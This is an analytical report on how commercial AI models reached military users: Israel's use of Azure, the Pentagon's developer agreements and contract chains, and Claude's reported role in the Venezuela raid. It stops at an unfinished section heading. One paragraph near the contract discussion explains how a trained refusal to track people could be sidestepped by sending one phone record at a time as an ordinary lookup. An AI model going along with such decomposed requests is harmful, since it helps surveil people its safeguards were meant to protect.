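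Closed developers' usage policies can therefore restrain a contractor only as long as their models are much better than open ones for the job. The advantage is probably large in difficult coding and analysis and small in the narrow, repetitive tasks that a vehicle's computer can handle, so developers may have the least influence over the uses closest to weapons. Losing Gemini might hinder Lockheed's engineers if Google withdrew it, but Nvidia could do nothing about a Nemotron model on an L3Harris truck and would not know what it was doing there. L3Harris might not know either unless the military shared the logs.

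Contractors that use open weights still depend on some suppliers. They would probably run the model on Nvidia's chips. Palantir also offers government agencies a system for training Nemotron on air-gapped networks, and Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported that agencies would own the resulting weights. L3Harris could presumably take its weights elsewhere as well, but it would have more trouble moving the hundreds of applications and 3.5 million data connections it has built in Palantir's software.

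## 2023 to 2025: Israel's military on Microsoft's cloud

Israel's military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft as an ordinary cloud customer, with no weapons maker or integrator in between. It began buying GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, according to *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian. That was two months before the Hamas attack of 7 October and five months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses. The ban probably did not apply, because the military's contract was with Microsoft, as the Pentagon's was in its trials that year.

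### What the Associated Press found

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report, found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the war began. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The reporters reviewed internal company data and documents, including one that described a $133 million contract between Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry. They also interviewed six current and former members of the army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of them anonymously.

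A 200-fold increase is a poor measure of how much AI the military used. It had only just begun to buy GPT-4 when the war started, so even moderate use would look like enormous growth. According to records that +972 Magazine obtained, the military's use of Azure's AI services in March 2024 was 64 times the level of the month before the war. The two investigations may have counted different services or started from different baselines. In the same records, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly AI consumption during the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter.

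Usage figures also can't show what people did with the output. Translating a million intercepted messages could cost about as much as drafting a million personnel letters. About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which makes combat or intelligence use more likely, but the records don't show whether GPT-4 ran on any of them.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He could then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions or for a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Analysts could compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to locate those people. One such system, Lavender, scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, according to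 The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

According to this account, commercial AI turned speech into searchable text, which Israeli systems and officers used to help pick targets. One officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, and that analysts independently examine each target with senior officers.

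Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the findings the first confirmation that armed forces were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. The officer's account supports her on Azure's transcription and translation tools. The evidence about OpenAI's models is weaker because the company data showed heavy use of them without identifying which ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, can invent text that nobody said, but nothing published ties Whisper to a particular Israeli error.

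OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military and that its usage policies prohibit customers from using its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. The denial of a partnership appears to be accurate, because Microsoft was the seller, but it does not show whether OpenAI knew the military was using its products. OpenAI did not answer +972 Magazine's questions about that.

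### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

In August 2025 The Guardian's *A million calls an hour* described how Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, used Azure. The unit is roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. The Guardian again worked with +972 Magazine and Local Call, and relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

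In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. From 2022 the unit used it to store the audio of millions of mobile calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Until then, the unit's own servers could hold only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure, the unit could typically keep calls for about a month, so officers could listen to the past calls of someone who had only just attracted their interest.

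According to the leaked files, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data may belong to other units. Sources described the unit's ambition as "a million calls an hour". At that rate it would collect 720 million calls in 30 days, and the Dutch storage would have room for nearly 17 minutes of each. The capacity fits the sources' description, but it can't prove what the stored data contained.

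Unit 8200 sources said officers used the archive to research bombing targets in Gaza, and that when planning a strike on someone in a crowded area, they examined calls made by people nearby. One source said officers searched the archive for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone without a good reason. Others said it had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. The leaked documents support the account of how the archive was stored, while the accounts of how it was used come from unnamed officers.

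Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, and that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes of the meeting. According to internal records seen by The Guardian, he suggested that the unit start with certain workloads and gradually move towards putting 70 percent of its data in Azure. After publication, the Israeli military said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's findings the next month are hard to reconcile with that denial.

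### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft had already investigated once by then. In May 2025 it confirmed that it sold Israel's defense ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation (Microsoft, 2025). After interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, the company and an outside firm reported finding no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. According to Ynetnews' *Microsoft aided Israel’s hostage rescue, denies tech used to harm civilians*, Microsoft would not name the firm and did not directly address claims that the military used OpenAI's technology to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

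On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations and said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions for one unit of the ministry. He did not say which AI services these were, so it is unclear whether they included OpenAI's models.

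Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) described the cutoff as the first time an American technology company had stopped providing services to Israel's military since the Gaza fighting began.

### What Microsoft could see

Smith said that Microsoft never opened the ministry's content during the review. Investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. A cloud host has to measure how much a customer stores, where, and which services it uses in order to bill for them, and it can do this without listening to the recordings.

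Smith wrote that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access "in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments are a promise rather than a technical barrier. Microsoft might also have been technically unable to read the files if the unit held its own encryption keys, but Smith did not mention encryption. Microsoft has a good reason to make such a promise, because banks and hospitals also use Azure and might leave a host that opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation.

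| Where the ministry's software ran | What Microsoft could see | What Microsoft could do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, including the Dutch data centres | Storage volumes, services used and its own correspondence, but it promised not to open content | Disable the subscription |
| The ministry's own servers | Nothing about how the ministry used the software | Probably refuse updates, support or new licences |
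| The Israeli government cloud, run by other companies | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle column is based on Microsoft's statements, and the last column is partly inference. Microsoft apparently logged GPT-4 prompts and answers on Azure by default in 2023, but its statements about the reviews do not mention any such logs.

Some of Microsoft's own staff may have known more than its investigators. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft for $10 million. In early 2022, according to The Guardian, Microsoft's engineers worked daily with Unit 8200 on security for the new storage area, and the documents suggest the engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Microsoft denies that it knew of any surveillance of civilians. The first review also had access to employees and internal documents, but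 it reported nothing wrong. The second started from a specific allegation about one unit and one kind of data, and within six weeks it found supporting evidence in Microsoft's records. So Microsoft's failure to notice was probably due as much to how it investigated as to its privacy rules.

### Switching off a cloud service, and moving the data

When a customer stores a file in a connected cloud or sends a prompt to a model there, the host's software checks that the request comes from an active account. If the host disables the account, every later request fails, wherever the customer is. Microsoft could therefore cut off access from its own offices. It could not have done this for software on a customer's air-gapped servers, which have no connection to Microsoft. This limit also matters in the later dispute over Claude.

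A customer can leave before its cloud host acts. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement. According to The Decoder, the Guardian later reported that the data seemed to have left the country after the article appeared, and its sources said Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also says the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, Microsoft may have shut down storage that was already largely empty.

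The cut-off could still have disrupted the unit's work, because the transcription, translation and search tools that officers have built around the recordings are harder to move than the recordings themselves. Engineers would have to rebuild those tools on the new cloud. Israel Hayom expected that the intelligence analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza might become less efficient in the short term. There is no public measurement of the actual effect.

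Amazon and Google might find it harder to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they beat Microsoft to Project Nimbus, Israel's $1.2 billion government cloud contract. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported a belief that their agreements make it difficult for them to cancel unilaterally, though it did not quote the terms. The two companies also promised to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in Europe could lead to orders restricting cloud services to the country, according to +972 Magazine.

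Rights groups objected that Microsoft had done too little. It had cut off one unit, but the records published in January 2025 showed dozens of units buying Azure services, including Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. In May 2026 EFF, a US digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. EFF had welcomed the cut-off as a positive step and complained that neither Google nor Amazon had replied substantively to similar letters. In Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint with the data protection regulator, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

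Armed forces, by contrast, worry that a foreign company can withdraw a service in wartime after a newspaper article. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but Israel Hayom warned that Israel's defence establishment could struggle to rely on Western technology if Amazon and Google followed Microsoft.

### Changes in 2026

In May 2026 Globes reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an internal investigation into the office's work with the defence ministry. Investigators had also examined other units' use of Microsoft's systems, and a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used them. Several managers in the office's governance department also left, and Microsoft put the office under its French subsidiary. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

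Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Covington's findings had not changed, and neither the law firm nor its technical consultants had opened the ministry's content. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer management of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and periodic reviews of its usage policies. It also promised better guidance for staff and pointed to a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. These measures might have helped in Unit 8200's case, where some employees apparently knew what the data was, but the measures would not let Microsoft see more of what a customer does on Azure.

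The closing summary also does not revisit the first review's conclusion that Microsoft's technology had harmed nobody in Gaza. In May 2025 the company said its terms prohibited any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, those terms would bar any army from using Azure to choose targets. The 2026 summary gives mass surveillance of civilians as its example of a prohibited use and does not mention targeting.

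Microsoft still sells the ministry cloud and AI services. Middle East Eye reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had signed a contract worth about $125 million with Israel in 2024, but the company did not confirm what the contract covered (Shehadi, 2026, *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza war*). It may be the $133 million contract that the Associated Press had already seen. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. By May, defence units had reportedly moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. If that continues, Microsoft will be able to cut off much less of the units' cloud work in any future dispute.

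## July 2025: the Pentagon signs with AI developers directly and keeps the intermediaries

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200's storage because it both sold and hosted the service. OpenAI and Anthropic usually did neither when their models reached military customers. That began to change in mid-2025. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). In the announcement, it also listed the other companies' platforms through which military staff would keep using AI models.

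### The four agreements

OpenAI signed first, in June. The Pentagon used an other transaction agreement and initially committed about $1.9 million, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. An official from the AI office told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company would "prototype agentic workflows" to take over people's mundane tasks, and that partnerships with other frontier developers would follow within weeks.

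The first sums were small compared with the ceilings. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement at just under $2 million, or 1 percent of the maximum. A later amendment extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar. HigherGov also lists a July agreement with AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, with the same ceiling and almost the same starting sum. The entry does not link AIQ Phase to any developer, but its title, "Frontier AI AIQ Prototype", suggests that the company signed for one of the four.

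The companies offered different things, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Anthropic offered Claude Gov and its business version of Claude, and said it would work with Pentagon teams to fine-tune results on the department's data. xAI offered Grok 4 and mission-specific tools, supported by its own staff. Google offered cloud services, including its own AI chips and air-gapped systems approved for secret and top-secret data. Google was therefore probably the only one of the four that could put its model on a classified network without using another company's cloud.

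### What the developers deliver and what they learn

The fullest account of the terms is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news site obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government blacked out much of the text, and some of the papers may be drafts. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that government lawyers first confirmed and then disowned one OpenAI document, which includes a disputed clause on how often models may refuse requests.

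All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief officials on how those models perform and what later ones might do, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. Their engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Much of this is consulting, which the Pentagon could not get by adding a model to its Azure account. That helps explain why it wanted direct agreements.

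The companies must also forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the Pentagon avoids "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called this a conflict of interest, arguing that developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies. The Pentagon has a reason to ask developers, because they usually know about their coming models before outsiders do. But it could ask for the test results and have someone else assess the risk.

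In return, the developers may receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. If the Navy gave OpenAI 500 sample questions about ship movements, with good answers, OpenAI's engineers would learn what naval analysts want to know and how precise the answers have to be, but not what analysts actually ask the model. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei in 2026 whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know, although his company had held one of these agreements for months.

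Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also contrasted the developers' public limits on autonomous weapons with their promise to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The papers indicate that the companies did more than sell access to a chatbot. However, the published passages do not identify any weapon, and "autonomous systems" could mean supply drones as easily as armed ones.

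The redacted parts might settle the question. Later versions of the agreements add deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and company confidentiality. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement has a section headed "System Oversight" whose text is entirely redacted. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

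### One model under two contracts

A contract covers only what the buyer orders under it. If an Army officer uses Claude in Maven to summarise a report, Palantir's terms apply, because the Army bought the software from Palantir and Palantir arranged the supply of the model. If Anthropic's engineers build a planning agent for the Pentagon's AI office that same week, the July agreement applies to their work. Anthropic could have different rights against the two users, even if both are running the same version of Claude.

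Even with the new agreements, the AI office relied on platforms that already had users and data. It said that combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's office would get general-purpose models through an Army workspace that runs on software from a company called Ask Sage. Other staff would use models embedded in Maven and in Advana, the Pentagon's analytics platform. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that the awards came months after Microsoft had won approval to run OpenAI's models at the highest classification level. xAI announced a second route on the day of its award, saying that federal agencies could buy Grok through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, DefenseScoop reported.

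Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's 2025 agreement covered classified networks. The blogger thezvi, drawing partly on private sources, wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it did, and that Palantir provided access under a separate contract. The Intercept describes classified networks as the subject of a follow-up deal, which Anthropic refused to sign in 2026 without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Either way, Claude was already on those networks through Palantir.

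thezvi also wrote that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, though he did not know whether the contract guaranteed this. Anthropic told a court that it has no visibility after deployment, and a court filing is better evidence than a blog post. Both could be partly true if engineers who sat with users saw some queries while the company had no right or means to see the rest.

### Four routes to a military user

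The four common routes differ in who signs with the government. In a cloud marketplace, a customer adds a model to its existing account with a host, much as AFRICOM did with Microsoft. The table shows the usual arrangements, but a particular contract may differ.

| Route | Who signs with the military | Who can enforce a usage policy | Who gets usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement | The developer | The developer, if the policy is part of the agreement | The developer if it runs the model, otherwise the military and its host |
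| Subcontract | A prime contractor such as Palantir | The prime against the military, and the developer only against the prime | The prime and the military |
| Cloud marketplace | The host | The host, and possibly the developer if the customer also accepted its licence | The host for quantities and billing, and the customer for any full logs |
| Reseller | A company such as Carahsoft | The reseller, with the developer's own right to claim uncertain | The reseller for orders, and whoever runs the model for prompts |

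The last column depends more on where the model runs than on who signs the contract. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, advises AI companies to find out where prompts, outputs and logs will be stored before they negotiate a defence contract. If an agency bought ChatGPT from Carahsoft and OpenAI ran it, OpenAI would receive the prompts without having a contract with the agency. If the Pentagon signed with Anthropic but ran Claude on an air-gapped network, Anthropic would not receive the prompts.

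A direct agreement also gives a developer only the rights it negotiated. When Google made a new deal with the Pentagon in 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

### What procurement rules do to a licence

US procurement rules require agencies to buy commercial software under the licence that the seller offers the public, as long as that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. A usage policy can therefore enter a government contract as part of an ordinary licence. According to LexBlog, the standard practice for sales through a reseller is that GSA reviews the developer's licence, approves it and adds it to the reseller's schedule contract, a standing agreement from which agencies place orders.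 The licence then applies to every order for that software.

GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018) also changes the licence. It adds a standard text to every commercial licence in the contract, and this text prevails over anything contrary in the licence when the user is a federal agency. The developer does not have to edit its licence. GSA (2018) also ranks the licence fourth in the order of precedence, below the list of what the agency is buying and the rules on payment and disputes.

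Outside GSA's contracts, it is less clear whether the supplier's licence or the contract takes precedence. The Environmental Protection Agency complained that the general federal clause for commercial purchases might allow the licence to override the contract. A developer could benefit from that uncertainty, but it would have to go to court to find out whether its licence prevails.

These rules mainly take away a developer's quickest way to enforce a ban on a particular use, though they don't remove the ban itself. A commercial customer that breaks a usage policy can lose its account the same day, but a federal contractor in a dispute must "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved. EPA listed licences that let the supplier terminate on its own as incompatible with that duty. Changes to a contract also need both sides' written agreement, so a developer that tightens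 its policy online has not necessarily changed the terms an agency already accepted.

GSA has proposed another rule for AI bought through its schedule contracts. Mondaq says it could add duties concerning government data, incident reporting and companies further down the chain, and could give the government ownership of customisations. A developer might then lose its rights in a version it fine-tuned for an agency.

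Other transaction agreements fall outside most of these rules, so the terms of the July agreements depend on what the two sides negotiated. A developer with a strong bargaining position could keep a right to withdraw its model that an ordinary contract would deny it. The Pentagon could also insist on terms that no public licence contains.

A developer that sells through a reseller may not be able to bring its own claim against the government. Avue Technologies, a software company, supplied the US Food and Drug Administration through Carahsoft. Avue accused the government of breaking its licence and claimed $41 million from it directly. In January 2022 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears such claims, dismissed the case, finding that the licence gave Avue no right to claim against the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court set that dismissal aside, according to *CAFC Releases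 Decision Addressing CBCA’s Jurisdiction over Software Developers* (2024). The court told the board to consider whether Avue was a party to a procurement contract, for example by reading its licence together with the agency's order or Carahsoft's contract. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, said the ruling eased a significant hurdle for companies in Avue's position, but the court decided only that Avue could make its argument.

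Would-be subcontractors have even less standing to challenge federal contracts. In 2025 the same appeals court ruled that one could not challenge a contract for AI image analysis, according to Mealey's *Divided En Banc Court Bars Nonbidder's Challenge To Federal AI Contract* (2025).

### A ban on its way to a command

Suppose a developer bans the use of its model to track people inside the United States without a court order. It licenses the model to a host, the host supplies an integrator, and the integrator sells its software to the Army, which gives a military command access. For the ban to hold, all three contracts must preserve it and the command must then follow it.

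The host can drop the ban immediately by selling the model under its own terms, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's models. If the licence required the host to pass the ban on to customers, the developer can sue or withhold the next version. The developer may hesitate to do either, because the host is often a big investor as well as a sales channel, as Microsoft is for OpenAI and Amazon is for Anthropic.

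Rewording is harder to notice. The host's lawyers might replace "track people without a court order" with "unlawful surveillance" in the host's contract with the integrator, which looks like a fair summary. thezvi quotes Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, arguing that a government lawyer could read "surveillance" in the narrow sense of US intelligence law. That sense doesn't cover the analysis of location data bought from commercial sellers, so a command could follow thousands of phones and still comply with the contract.

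The developer in this example has no contract with the integrator, so it can complain only to the host, unless the host's contract with the integrator gives the developer a third-party right to enforce the ban. A developer that has a contract with the integrator, as Anthropic did with Palantir, can sue the integrator, but only for breaking the integrator's own promises.

The Army can override whatever is left of the ban. If its contract with the integrator allows all lawful uses and ranks above the licence, the ban doesn't stop any lawful use. Officials can also accept a rule but add an exception. In the 2026 negotiations, according to thezvi, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers thought that phrase would let the Pentagon escape the promise. If the integrator had promised the host to pass the ban on, the host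 could sue the integrator, and the developer could press the host to do so. Nobody would have a claim against the Army, because it never accepted the ban.

Suppose that every company copied the ban word for word and the Army accepted it. At the command, an administrator agrees to the terms on everyone's behalf. A staff officer builds a workflow that matches phone locations to home addresses, and an analyst who has never seen the ban runs it, which puts the Army in breach. The integrator's logs may show the breach, but its confidentiality promises probably prevent it from telling the developer. If the developer reads about it in a newspaper, it can ask for a claim to be brought through the host and the integrator, but the integrator would then have to accuse its own customer. The developer could also try to bring its own claim, as Avue did. Meanwhile, the integrator has to keep the software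 running.

A developer that also has a direct agreement with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did, can threaten to stop providing briefings, engineers and prototypes under that agreement. But the command's tracking does not breach the agreement unless it also covers models the Pentagon gets from other suppliers.

The developer could instead train the model to refuse to track people, and no lawyer along the chain could drop or reword that rule. An integrator with permission to fine-tune the model might still weaken the refusal, and the model would have to recognise that it was tracking someone. If the workflow sends one phone record at a time and asks only for the nearest address, each request looks like an ordinary lookup.

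## January and February 2026: the raid in Venezuela and what Anthropic could find out

Anthropic had a contract with its integrator, and the integrator had accepted a version of Anthropic's usage policy. Few developers in these chains had both. Even so, in January 2026 Anthropic could learn what the military had done with Claude only by asking.

On 3 January US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. The mission included bombing several sites in Caracas. No Americans died. Cuba and Venezuela each said they had lost dozens of soldiers and security staff. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The article, which To Vima (2026) also carried, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic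 would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation.

### What Claude did

News reports drew on different sources and gave different accounts of when the military used Claude. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two people who said the military used the model during the active operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, or that the use came through Palantir. *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a person familiar with the assault who mentioned only preparation. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the capture.

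These accounts could all be true, but none describes what the model was used to do. "Used in the raid" could mean that a staff officer shortened a weather report with the model, or that an analyst asked it which building Maduro was sleeping in. Fox News (2026) suggested that such a model could sort intercepted calls or compare travel and financial records to confirm a target's location, but it was listing possibilities, not reporting on the raid.

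Albergotti himself thought that Claude "played no meaningful role". People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of one of its custom applications. That estimate covers Palantir's products in general and comes from people who sell them. Even a component that makes up a tenth of the software might matter, for example if it writes the summary that a commander reads. In September, Martinez (2026) wrote in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* that a federal court ruling had confirmed Claude's involvement, though its function remained undisclosed. She relied on a correspondent's post on X, so her article adds little evidence.

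The use of Claude in the raid does not seem to have broken the Anthropic rules that applied to it. The Journal pointed out that Anthropic's public guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence, and SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* added that they restrict "battlefield management applications". But the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a looser military version. Its best-known bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, do not obviously cover a raid by human troops on a foreign leader. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, wrote in a March memo that the terms "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's order does not name the raid or Palantir, but the description fits both.

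### The question to Palantir

Soon after the raid, someone at Anthropic spoke to someone at Palantir about it. No one has published their exact words, named either person, or explained what led Anthropic to ask, weeks before the first press reports.

| Account | Who asked | What they asked | How it came across |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal's sources, as relayed by SAN | An employee | How the military had used Claude | Not described |
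| A senior administration official, in Axios | The company | Whether the military had used Claude in the raid | Anthropic might disapprove |
| Semafor's sources, in Albergotti | An official, at a regular check-in between the companies | Not quoted | Anthropic disapproved |
| Michael's declaration, as described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | An unnamed executive | Whether the use was proper | Reason for the question not stated |

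The accusation became stronger as people repeated it. The senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that the question implied possible disapproval, because "people were shot" in the raid. Another administration official told the Washington Post that Anthropic had "expressed concern". By 19 February, *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) was citing Axios for the claim that Anthropic had contacted Palantir "to raise concerns". Most of this seems to come from one Palantir executive's impression of one conversation, which officials then described to several reporters, so agreement among the articles is weak confirmation.

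Anthropic said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. It also said it had not discussed this with industry partners, including Palantir, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception might cover an engineer asking at a regular check-in how Claude had performed on 3 January, so the Journal's account and the denial could both be accurate. The official's account is harder to reconcile with the denial, and Anthropic's spokesman called Semafor's version "false".

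The litigation did not settle the matter. The government's record does not show whether the questioner doubted that Claude could do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to the use.

### Why asking caused the trouble

Anthropic could not read the prompts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to describe a secret raid to a supplier. The other possible source was Palantir, whose software could have kept a record of what users asked. But the Pentagon was Palantir's customer, and according to Albergotti, Palantir does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, as a matter of principle.

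A Pentagon official told Fox News that the Palantir executive passed the conversation on because he was "alarmed". He also had commercial reasons for alarm, because Palantir's software would fail for military users if Anthropic withdrew Claude. Military planners told Semafor that they feared relying on a company like Palantir and then losing access to its product in the middle of an operation. Palantir was Anthropic's only likely source of information about the raid, and it therefore had good reason to tell the military that Anthropic had asked.

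Anthropic told reporters that "we work closely with our partners to ensure compliance" with its policies. It is hard to see how partners could help with this unless Anthropic asked them what their customers were doing. If it really had discussed only technical matters, it probably had not checked this operation at all. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied. Without logs, Anthropic must have based that confidence largely on what partners and officials chose to tell it.

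Confirmation that Claude was used would not have told Anthropic much either. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that people who review the intelligence and decide what to bomb provide the kind of supervision that campaigners want. But they may still come to depend on the AI to pick the candidate targets, and how carefully they check those is a separate question. To judge this, Anthropic would have needed the prompts, the answers and some account of what the officers did next. Palantir might have had the prompts and answers, but probably could not lawfully have shared them.

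### Compliance check or interference

Michael explained the Pentagon's alarm on a podcast, which Ma (2026) summarised for Fortune in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. He wondered what would happen if the software went down, or the model refused a request, in "the next fight like this one". He told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about his worry, and the leadership realised that it depended on one AI supplier and had no alternative.

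Officials had some grounds to think Anthropic might say no. Semafor reported in September 2025 that the company had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic also controlled whether the Pentagon would get the next version of Claude, and someone who heard second-hand that it was asking about a raid could reasonably wonder whether it would supply that version.

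But a question asked after the raid could not have interfered with it. Anthropic could not switch off the military's copy of Claude, and Michael identified nothing the company did to stop its use. He wrote in his memo that the questioning came "during a time of active military operations", which is vague enough to cover the weeks after 3 January. The court saw no basis for fearing sabotage because of one question that was not accompanied by any action.

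The risk of an unwanted refusal was real, but it had little to do with the question. A model refuses because of its training or filters, whether or not anyone at the developer later calls a partner. Testing would catch some refusals in advance, and a second supplier would limit the damage from the rest. Michael himself saw the need for a second supplier, telling the podcast "I need redundancy". That was a sensible response to depending on one company, regardless of whether anyone at Anthropic had mentioned Venezuela.

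The evidence fits a compliance check, or an ordinary technical conversation that the listener misread, better than it fits interference. The missing words could change how tactful the question looks. If an executive had said outright that he disliked the raid, the Pentagon could fairly have considered that opinion when choosing its next supplier, but stating it would not have been an attempt to control an operation.

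OpenAI's staff also learned late about the Pentagon's 2023 trials of the company's technology, as did Microsoft's management about Unit 8200's use of its technology to store phone calls. Once Microsoft started looking, it was in the best position of the three because, as the host, it could search its own business records and disable subscriptions. OpenAI's models reached the Pentagon under Microsoft's terms, so OpenAI may have had no rule to enforce. Anthropic had a rule and a contract but no records, and the attempt to find out what had happened damaged its relationship with the customer. Microsoft, by contrast, kept selling to Israel's defence ministry after a much more intrusive investigation.

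### How the talks broke down

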